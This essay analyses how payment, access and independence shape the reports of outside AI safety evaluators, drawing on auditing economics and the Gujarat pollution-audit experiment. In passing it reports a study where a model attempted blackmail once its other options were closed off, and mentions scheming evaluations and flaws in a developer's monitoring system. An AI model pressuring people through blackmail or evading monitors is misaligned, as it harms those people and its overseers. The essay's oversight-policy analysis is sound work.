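The developer has a lot to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. The developer can also offer an evaluator continued access, which is unusually convenient because it is very valuable to the evaluator but takes only some of the developer's staff time and carries some risk of leaks. Giving access is legal, and a developer that doesn't renew it needn't explain why.

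The prospect of losing access can influence people even if no developer ever revokes it. In 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing of their released models. They argued, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, that the risk of losing an account could by itself deter researchers who needed it for other work. On-site access at a developer is much harder to replace than an ordinary account.

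It would be a mistake for a donor or a government to correct the evaluator's incentives by paying a bonus for bad news. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, who can't fabricate proof, an AI evaluator has some freedom to produce an alarming result. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly do things their developers don't want. The institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known study, Anthropic researchers got a model to attempt blackmail after repeatedly closing off its other options. They defended this as a demonstration of what a model can do under particular circumstances. That is reasonable, but a bonus for each such demonstration would lead evaluators to produce many of them. It would be better to protect the evaluator's access whatever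 it reports.

### One client against the others

Unlike Tirole's supervisor, who deals with a single agent, most auditors have many clients. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo based a theory of auditor independence on this fact. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her argument, which begins with the auditor having to learn about each new client.

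Suppose an audit costs the auditor 100 in the first year and 70 in the second, because by then the auditor knows the company's books. A rival would still have to learn them, so the incumbent can charge almost 100 in the second year and make a profit of about 30. Firms competing for the job expect this profit and bid the first year's fee down to about 70. The winner therefore loses about 30 in the first year and breaks even only if it keeps the client for the second. Economists call the second-year profit a *client-specific quasi-rent*. It gives the client bargaining power, because the client can take it away by changing auditors.

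The auditor's other clients, however, give it a reason not to conceal problems, because they might leave if they found out. Suppose concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, and that every other client would then leave. An auditor with 20 clients like the one above would risk losing 570 from the other 19, so concealment would cost it 57 on average to protect 30. An auditor with two clients would risk losing only 30 from the other one, so concealment would cost it 3 on average. DeAngelo therefore expected larger audit firms to be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats diversified fee income as the key element of an auditor's private incentives for quality.

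DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. An auditor that discovers 80% of breaches and reports half of those scores 0.4, and so does one that discovers 40% and reports them all. The first needs more independence, while the second needs more skill or better access. Anyone who sees only the published reports will struggle to tell the two auditors apart.

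Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. They also thought the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a breach was vague, and that the early evidence on whether investors care about size was weak. In one study they review, the share prices of 51 companies tended to rise when a company moved to one of the eight largest accounting firms and fall when it left one, but the average differences were not statistically significant.

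The theory needs more adjustment for AI. An evaluator inside a developer surely has a lot to learn, and because METR takes no fees, its equivalent of the quasi-rent is access. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator can't spread its dependence over dozens of them. It is also unclear whether other developers would punish concealment. An audit client wants investors to believe its accounts, so an auditor known for hiding things is no use to it. A developer may feel the same way about an evaluator, or it may see a very candid one as a liability. Donors, governments, other researchers and potential recruits are probably the most likely to punish an organisation like METR for concealment.

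Auditors in the United States have another reason to be careful, because investors can sue them for negligence. Rothenberg notes that this liability barely exists in some other countries, and that researchers have suggested auditors there rely mainly on reputation. AI evaluators seem closer to the auditors in those countries.

Developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to stop trade secrets leaking, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters. This would further weaken evaluators' outside relationships. If the rule applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would have only one developer and nothing comparable to lose elsewhere. If it applied only to individuals, METR could still place different people at Anthropic and OpenAI, though each of them would depend heavily on one developer. DeAngelo treats the audit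 firm as a single decision-maker, but a partner whose career rests on one large client may be much more dependent on that client than the firm is.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

An evaluator that hides nothing can still work on the wrong things. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Both can be right, because incentive pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

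In their model, the agent divides effort between a task the principal can measure and one it can't. People do some work without any bonus, because up to a point they enjoy it. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each extra unit of the measured task is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more of the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much each unit of measured work raises the cost of doing a bit more unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work gets harder as the agent does more of it. The ratio works out as the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for every extra unit of measured work.

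Suppose one more scripted test is worth 5 to the public and an hour of open-ended investigation is worth 8. If each test displaces half an hour of investigation, the best bonus per test is 5 − 4 = 1. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is 5 − 8 = −3, so paying evaluators by the test does harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove, for a case where the work is worthless unless some of the unmeasured task gets done, that the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the party paying can measure the other task well.

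A fixed grant from donors seems right on this basis, since an evaluator's tests are easier to count than its thoroughness, but the developer can still reward the evaluator by renewing its access. In deciding whether to renew, the developer will look at things it can observe, such as punctuality, discretion and the number of bugs its engineers could fix. None of these is bad, but an evaluator that concentrates on them may spend less time questioning whether the developer's overall safety argument is sound.

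Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating jobs so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks and another gets the rest. One organisation could run standard tests for a fee, while another investigated whatever it found suspicious on a fixed grant. They also conclude that an employer should restrict outside work most when the work it wants is hard to measure. This gives a developer a reason, besides protecting trade secrets, to limit an evaluator's work for others, whereas DeAngelo's theory suggests the public is better served when an evaluator has many clients.

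### An example of the decision to report

In an invented example that combines these pressures, an evaluator finds that a developer's safeguard doesn't work and must decide whether to say so publicly. Future access to the developer is worth 10 to the evaluator, and an adverse report would end that access with probability 0.9. If the evaluator keeps quiet, others find out with probability 0.2, in which case it loses relationships elsewhere worth 40.

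Reporting then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × 40 = 8. Silence pays, though only by 1. More generally, reporting pays when

q × R > p × A,

where q is the probability of discovery, R the value of the other relationships, p the probability of losing access after an adverse report and A the value of that access.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | What pays |
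|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 8 | Silence |
| Other relationships are worth 50 | 9 | 10 | Reporting |
| Guaranteed access cuts the chance of losing it to 0.5 | 5 | 8 | Reporting |
| Exclusivity reduces the other relationships to 20 | 9 | 4 | Silence |
| Embedding raises the value of access to 20 | 18 | 8 | Silence |

With the other numbers unchanged, reporting is the better choice for the evaluator once the other relationships are worth more than 45, or once the chance of losing access falls below 0.8. So a fairly weak guarantee would be enough here, such as the one in the table, which leaves the evaluator with an even chance of losing access, perhaps because the developer can decline to renew when the agreement ends.

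In this example, embedding makes silence more attractive because the investments that expose the evaluator to hold-up also give it more to lose by offending the developer. But an embedded team will probably find more problems, which could easily make embedding worthwhile.

Strictly, p should count only the risk of being dropped that the adverse report adds. If the developer would drop the evaluator with probability 0.1 even after a favourable report, the adverse report adds 0.8, the expected loss from reporting is 8, and the evaluator is indifferent. Evaluators therefore have less reason to stay quiet when developers change evaluators on a fixed schedule than when developers renew agreements at will.

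OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research addresses part of the problem. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo's six people are to work inside OpenAI for only four months, and the right to publish an unfavourable finding doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will invite them back.

### Evaluators with a mission

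In the example, the evaluator cares only about access and reputation, but many real evaluators took up the work because they are worried about AI. Beth Barnes, for instance, seems a very unlikely candidate for tacit collusion. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts how she left OpenAI in 2022 and founded what became METR, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and as "not very good at navigating political things".

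Economic theory allows for this. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent that shares the principal's objective needs no incentive pay, and Vafai (2017) adds human morals to the model of principal, supervisor and agent. In the example above, an evaluator that would give up 3 units to avoid concealment, whether or not anyone would find out, loses 11 units by staying silent and 9 by reporting. METR's record fits this account reasonably well, including its blunt denial that its 2023 tests were audits.

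But a mission can also make access more valuable. An evaluator who thinks the next model may be catastrophic has a strong reason to be present when the developer trains it. If that raises the value of access from 10 to 15, the evaluator loses 13.5 by reporting and 11 by staying silent, so even a conscientious evaluator keeps quiet. Silence may even be the right choice if the current finding is minor and the evaluator's presence later would prevent something much worse. But evaluators in this position are judging their own usefulness, and the public can't check their reasoning.

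Evaluators' missions also don't stop developers from favouring evaluators who tend to find less. If developers did this, the published reports would be too reassuring even if every evaluator were honest. OpenAI's choices in November are evidence against such favouritism, since METR had published unflattering findings about the company only weeks before.

### Staff who might speak out

An organisation that decides to stay quiet still has to rely on its staff to do so. Suppose six people know about the finding, as many as Apollo is sending to OpenAI, and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. This raises the expected loss from silence from 8 to about 10.6, which makes reporting the better choice, though with five people it would be only barely better.

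This safeguard depends on people feeling able to speak. If each person had a 2.5% chance of speaking, the cost of silence would be about 5.6. Confidentiality agreements could easily lower the chance to that level. The chances also may not be independent, because colleagues who share an employer and friends may all keep quiet for the same reason.

The developer's own employees can also reveal problems or point the evaluator towards them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation, and it isn't clear from the public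 facts who is right. Either way, employees who believe Balesni will be more careful around evaluators, which makes problems less likely to come out and may keep the evaluator from finding them at all.

### When a developer wants bad news

The 0.9 may also be far too high. A developer that learns about a flaw before release can fix it, which is usually better for the developer than a public failure. After a pilot review by METR and Redwood, OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and said the findings had helped strengthen those safeguards, according to CNA. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

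OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. On 22 October, two months after METR staff had helped to write the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood made the flaws in the monitoring system public. OpenAI still signed its November agreement with METR. That would be surprising if OpenAI punished adverse reports nine times out of ten, but this evidence comes from only one developer, at a time when it badly needed evaluators with good reputations.

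A developer can also reduce an evaluator's access without ending it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged the new assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI may have been reacting to earlier findings, or it may have been exercising ordinary caution about a very ambitious proposal.

The kind of bad news also matters. An engineer will usually be grateful for a bug report, but a conclusion that the developer should not release its model, or that its public safety argument is wrong, has no quick fix and could cost the developer a lot of money. A developer can sincerely want to hear both kinds of news in private but want only the bug reports to become public. The objection is therefore a good one if the evaluator works for the developer, but if the evaluator works for the public, it applies mainly to findings the developer can fix.

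### Telling these explanations apart

The most direct test is to compare evaluators' access before and after adverse reports. If developers retaliate, evaluators should get fewer days of access, narrower scopes or slower renewals after publishing serious criticism, but not after delivering it privately. If developers value early warnings, access should hold steady or improve in both cases. Researchers would need a record of what evaluators requested as well as what they got, because a developer can refuse a request without cancelling existing access.

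Comparing an evaluator's reports from different stages of its relationship with a developer would help to separate commitment to its mission from fear of losing access. A purely mission-driven evaluator should write much the same report in the first month of a guaranteed term as in the month before a renewal decision. One that worries about access should be blunter when its term is guaranteed, and bluntest in its last report before it leaves for good. An evaluator that is saving its influence for later should report grave findings whatever the consequences but leave out minor ones.

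DeAngelo's theory predicts that, given the same model and the same access, evaluators with several developers and funders will report more problems than those that depend on one. Comparing existing reports wouldn't establish this, since the larger evaluators may be better at finding problems. Somebody other than the evaluator could plant ten known flaws in a test system, then count how many the evaluator reports to the developer and how many it publishes. If it reported eight to the developer and published three, and confidentiality didn't account for the difference, it would have a problem with independence. If it found only three and published them all, it would need better tools, more time or more access.

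## What independence means and how payment affects it

An evaluator that would lose money by criticising a developer isn't fully independent of it. An evaluator funded entirely by donors isn't fully independent either if it may test only what the developer picks. Independence includes several freedoms, and evaluators often have some without the others. Changing who funds an evaluator directly affects only its freedom to criticise without losing money.

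### Five kinds of independence

An evaluator has *independence in selection* if someone other than the developer chooses who does the work and what they examine. It has *financial independence* if its income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. *Independence of method* is the freedom to decide how to test, and *independence of conclusions* is the freedom to decide what the results mean. *Independence in reporting* is the freedom to tell outsiders about those conclusions without suffering for it.

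Evaluators have the least control over their own selection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a practice in which developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. OpenAI also approves the individual members of some of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones.

The risk assessments listed on METR's website are rough evidence that evaluators rarely choose which models they test. Of the 22 listed between March 2023 and September 2026, METR labels 19 "partnership" and three "no company involvement". Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights, so METR could test them without asking the developers.

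Evaluators' freedom to choose their methods varies more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods. In methodology reviews, they critique OpenAI's methods. For example, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review the experiment because few of them had the infrastructure to run it. In expert probing, specialists test a model with their own scenarios and record their judgements in a structured survey. All three can produce honest answers, but a reviewer of OpenAI's experiment is more likely to miss a danger that OpenAI never thought to look for.

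An evaluator can also be independent in some respects but not others. According to OpenAI's November announcement, which thezvi quotes, METR's first alignment assessment covers a single large training run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. In 2023, METR used its own methods on GPT-4 and reached its own conclusions, but had no right to publish them.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classifies evaluations by the evaluator's contractual ties to the developer. *First-party* evaluation is done in-house, *second-party* evaluation is research under contract to the developer, and *third-party* evaluation involves no contract with the developer, though some cases fall between these categories. By this classification, METR's tests of DeepSeek were third-party, while embedded evaluation looks much more like second-party work. Developers and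 most journalists still call all outside evaluation "third-party", which can make an evaluator sound more independent than it is.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent *in fact* if nothing improper influences their judgement, and independent *in appearance* if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that nothing does. An auditor can have either kind without the other. The distinction matters because outsiders can't observe an evaluator's state of mind and have to judge its independence by its circumstances.

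Suppose 30% of safeguards have a serious flaw, and a good evaluator finds 80% of those flaws. If readers are certain that the evaluator reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. If they think there is a 50% chance that it would hide a flaw it found, a clean report lowers the chance only to 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. Their doubt makes the report much less informative to them, even if the evaluator was honest.

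That loss mostly affects favorable reports. If an evaluator with close ties to a developer reports a serious flaw, readers have little reason to suspect that it made the flaw up. The more confident a developer is in its model, the more reason it has to want an evaluator that looks independent, because only such an evaluator can convince readers that a clean report is true.

Strict rules about appearances would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British systems assurance consultancy, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that even Miles Brundage, the leading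 advocate of formal AI audits, used to run teams at OpenAI.

METR has handled the problem mainly by disclosing its ties. NPR reports that METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Disclosure is better than silence, but readers still don't know how much to discount a report whose author has a friend at the developer. Disclosure works better for ties that readers can compare, such as the share of an evaluator's budget that comes from one company.

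### What four statements require

In 2026, researchers, evaluators and developers each tried to define independence. The first and most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), defines an audit as rigorous third-party work that uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. It requires auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence".

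The proposed safeguards address several of the five freedoms. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving from industry to auditing, or the reverse, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would define their own metrics and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

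Freedom from commercial or political influence makes more sense as an aim than as a literal requirement, which would rule out nearly everyone now doing this work, including state institutes whose governments have a view about the industry. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so likely auditors helped to write the rules for auditors, though the paper says that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim. A self-serving group would probably have left out the cooling-off periods, which would make it harder for such organisations to hire.

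In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they also argue embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

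OpenAI published its own principles the same month. According to Reuters, they call for agreeing on scope and access before testing, disclosing methods and conflicts of interest, and letting assessors control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that developers would get time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also lists four areas for assessment, including whether the evidence in its safety cases (structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately) holds up and whether its training rewards deception. OpenAI says assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions, but an assessor that wanted to ask whether OpenAI should be training the model at all would have to persuade OpenAI to widen the scope.

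In October, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, as well as what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides establish a working relationship. A new evaluator may misunderstand how Anthropic's systems work, but Anthropic could point out such mistakes through comments alone. An approval right gives Anthropic more control, and it applies when the evaluator is least able to resist, because the evaluator presumably wants to move to the better terms.

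All these statements call for evaluators to reach their own conclusions. They differ more on business ties, which the letter's signatories want to prohibit and OpenAI's principles, in Reuters' summary, require to be disclosed. The demand for protection from retaliation is perhaps the letter's most useful addition, because editorial control does little to help an evaluator that fears losing its access.

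The largest gap is still that developers choose their own evaluators. Standard terms would make it less useful to shop around for a lenient evaluator, but a developer could still prefer one whose staff tend to ask easier questions. Closing that gap would require someone other than the developer to appoint the evaluator.

### METR: no fees, but free tokens

METR satisfies most definitions of financial independence. It refuses fees for its evaluations and, according to NPR, takes nothing from AI companies or their employees except access and free use of models. It can refuse their money because donors fund it. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments, more than five times the $13.6 million in total contributions that CNBC (2026) reports for 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so its annual budget has probably grown by less than that.

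The exception for model access matters because developers give METR tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, which covers part of its ordinary running costs. METR has acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR could buy tokens for released models at the public price, and with $71 million in commitments it could presumably afford many. But nobody sells access to unreleased models, so METR would still depend on developers for it, however much donors gave.

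The Hugging Face investigation shows how this can affect a report. METR took no payment from OpenAI for it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also told Reuters that the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their concern is sensible, but it is the kind of influence that financial independence is supposed to prevent, and it arose without any payment.

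Refusing fees doesn't guarantee freedom in reporting either. Tom's Guide reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. A paid evaluator with no such editing clause would have had more freedom on this point.

Working with several developers at once may help an evaluator stay independent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR thanked them for allowing more editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations. The developers may have allowed this because any one that insisted on stricter terms would have stood out from the other three, although METR's growing reputation could also explain it.

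### Accenture: a fee and a shared business

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more conventional conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays its evaluator directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluation, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

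Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership with a joint business group, and Accenture encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's tools. Tom's Guide reports that each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture therefore has some stake in the evaluation's conclusion, because businesses are more likely to buy a model they believe is safe.

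Suppose, using invented figures, that Accenture made a yearly profit of 20 from evaluating Anthropic and 50 from helping customers adopt Claude. If an adverse report put off a tenth of those customers, Accenture would lose 5 a year even if Anthropic did not retaliate. If Anthropic retaliated by ending both relationships, Accenture would lose 70 a year. Having a neutral fund pay for the evaluation would protect only the 20 from evaluation.

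DeAngelo's argument about large auditors favours Accenture, which has many other clients to lose. The argument is less reassuring about managers whose targets depend on selling Claude, but Accenture could keep those managers from influencing Faculty's work or its staff's bonuses. When NPR asked Accenture about the conflict, Accenture referred it to the two companies' press releases, which didn't mention the conflict.

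On the terms reported, the arrangement appears to fail the open letter's test, assuming that a joint business group counts as significant commercial business. It could pass a much weaker test based on disclosure. Faculty may still do excellent work. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical", and no published finding yet suggests that Faculty has been lenient towards Anthropic. The objection is that outsiders have less reason to rely on Faculty's reports, particularly the favourable ones.

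### OpenAI: pay for those who want it

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in cash, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. The company argues that evaluators need stable funding, and says that no payment depends on the results of an assessment.

This last rule is important, but it covers only the current payment. An evaluator that receives 10 this year whatever it reports could still lose the 10 it hopes for next year if OpenAI decides whom to hire again. A commitment to pay for several years would protect it better, as would a rule that someone other than OpenAI decides on renewals.

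Different forms of pay also create different kinds of dependence. An evaluator can spend cash on anything, including work on other developers' models. OpenAI credits are useful only for OpenAI's own models, so they tie the evaluator's research to OpenAI and encourage the evaluator to build tools around those models. But credits are less likely than cash to fund salaries, and an organisation that has hired ten people because of a contract will find it hard to give that contract up.

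OpenAI's 2025 post describes its general policy but doesn't list which evaluators accepted what compensation. Readers of an OpenAI assessment would learn more if each report stated the amount and form of any compensation and its share of the evaluator's budget. The AEF-1 standard already includes questions about conflicts of interest, so evaluators could disclose these details without waiting for OpenAI.

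Payment is also weak evidence of whom a project serves. thezvi thinks Goodfire's project for OpenAI's researchers looks a lot like contract work, though it may still do more for safety than another public report.

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, contrasted auditors who have real employee-level access with auditors "being hired to do a specific job", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In his view, a narrow assignment limits independence whether or not the auditor is paid. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

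### When rivals test each other

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried an arrangement in which the evaluator does not depend on fees. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. They relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them, but judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at respecting which instructions take priority, but did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training.

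Rival developers have some advantages as evaluators. They have expertise and computing power that most nonprofits lack, and they don't rely on each other for income. Readers can also tell which way a rival is likely to be biased and allow for it. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make OpenAI's models look bad, so its favourable judgement of o3 is more believable than it would be from a company that sells o3.

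Rivals that evaluate each other can retaliate. If Anthropic publishes a damaging finding about OpenAI's model, it can expect OpenAI to look harder at Claude next time. Two companies that repeat the evaluations every year could easily settle into mild criticism without discussing it. They also share an interest in persuading governments that the industry can check itself. Comparing who paid whom would not reveal either problem.

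The exercise also didn't cover the period before a model's release, when outside testing matters most. The companies tested models that were already public, and GPT-5 wasn't available during the testing period. A developer would be much more reluctant to show a competitor its unreleased model and training records. Cross-testing therefore seems useful as an extra check on released models, but it can't replace evaluators that developers trust with confidential information.

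### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases shows what would happen to the same evaluator if somebody else chose and paid it. The best evidence on that comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

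Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the others to hire auditors as usual.

The reform changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called *back-checking*. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-check readings.

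Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine matter in smoke), but back-checks put the true figure at 59%. So at least half of the plants were breaking the limit while holding a report that cleared them. Many of the false readings clustered just below the limit.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from the reformed plants getting more honest auditors.

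The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the usual system, a modest fall relative to the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. This matters because more honest reports would have been of limited use if plants had kept polluting as much as before.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison of the same auditors under two sets of rules matters most for AI developers and evaluators, because it suggests that hiring people of good character is not enough when the rules reward them for pleasing the client. AI evaluators may well be more honest to begin with than Gujarat's auditors, since many took up the work out of concern about AI. If so, reform would reduce false reports by less, because there would be fewer to prevent.

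The Gujarat experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve by itself. A developer that paid into a neutral fund but still picked its evaluator would be making one of those changes and omitting at least two others. An evaluator that wanted to be picked again the next year would still have a reason to please the developer.

Random assignment removes an evaluator's incentive to please a developer in order to be rehired. If a lottery matched four qualified evaluators one-to-one with four developers each year, each evaluator would have a 25% chance of returning to the same developer the next year, even after an adverse report. But in three years out of four, on average, it would have to start again with unfamiliar systems and staff. That matters little when the job is to measure smoke, but a great deal when the evaluator has to learn how a developer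 trains its models.

Longer terms would preserve more of this knowledge. If the lottery took place every three years and the developer couldn't end a term early, evaluators would have time to learn, and their reports still wouldn't affect where they went next. But a lottery requires evaluators who can replace each other, and a specialist in biological risks can't take over a study of deceptive behaviour. The organisers would have to run a separate draw in each field, and in some fields only two or three organisations might qualify. Developers worried about trade secrets would also object to showing their systems to a succession of evaluators who then move on to competitors.

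Back-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluation, because Gujarat had a numerical limit and an accepted way of measuring emissions. If an auditor reports a reading below the limit and a second team measures double the limit shortly afterwards, the first reading is probably wrong. Two competent, honest AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because they wrote different prompts.

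Checkers could still verify part of the work by rerunning an evaluator's recorded tests on the same version of the model, which would catch invented or badly scored results. They could also search the records for serious findings the evaluator left out of its report. Another expert would have to judge whether the evaluator asked the right questions. Brundage and colleagues propose paying for independent analysis of audit quality and creating a body to supervise auditors, which could carry out such checks.

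An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be risky in AI evaluation until better standards exist. If evaluators earned more when their results matched a second team's, they would have a reason to copy that team's usual methods. An evaluator that found something new would look inaccurate because nobody else had found it. A fixed fee with random checks for fabrication seems safer for now.

Plants in Gujarat also had to let the auditor in, and the regulator could penalise them or close them down. AI developers mostly have no such obligation and face no such penalties. Reforming evaluators' pay could therefore make their reports more truthful without giving developers much more reason to act on them, so the fall in emissions is the Gujarat result that is hardest to apply to AI.

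### Four ways to pay

*Direct fees* are the simplest way to fund evaluators. The companies that create the risk pay for checking it, and the funding can grow quickly. Investors will also back evaluators that expect paying customers. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. But Freedman warned that evaluators dependent on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. The Gujarat results suggest this worry is realistic.

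*Philanthropy* breaks the financial tie to the developer and can pay for open-ended research that no customer would order. It has been less reliable than METR's recent success suggests. In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported that the organisation was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments and that its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising. Donors can also lose interest, or have conflicts of interest if their wealth is in AI companies' shares. It is also a little odd for charities to pay to check some of the world's most valuable companies.

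In a *pooled industry fund*, developers pay voluntarily into a common account, and a board decides which evaluators to support. A *levy* is similar, except that the law requires developers to pay. The following invented example compares the four funding arrangements. Four developers each spend 25 a year on five evaluators, so each evaluator receives 5 from each developer, or 20 in total. Under philanthropy, donors provide the same 20. One evaluator then publishes a report that angers one developer.

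| Source of money | How the developer can use money to punish the evaluator | What the evaluator loses | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | It stops hiring that evaluator | 5 of its 20 | It has to find a replacement |
| Philanthropy | It can't | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Pooled fund | It leaves the fund | 5 of its 20, as does every other evaluator | It loses the support of all five evaluators and has to explain why |
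| Levy | It can't, unless the law changes | Nothing | Not applicable |

If the developer leaves the pooled fund, the evaluator loses as much as it would have lost in direct fees. The fund helps because the developer is much less likely to take such a drastic and visible step. It gives more protection to an evaluator that would otherwise get all its income from one developer, because that developer could then take away at most 5 instead of 20.

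These benefits depend on who controls the board. If the four developers appoint its members, they can agree to cut off an evaluator that has embarrassed any of them. The fund could then be worse than direct fees, because an evaluator paid directly can still work for the other three developers if one drops it. The developers therefore shouldn't decide on grants. Multi-year grants would also help, because the board would have fewer occasions to reconsider an evaluator after a critical report.

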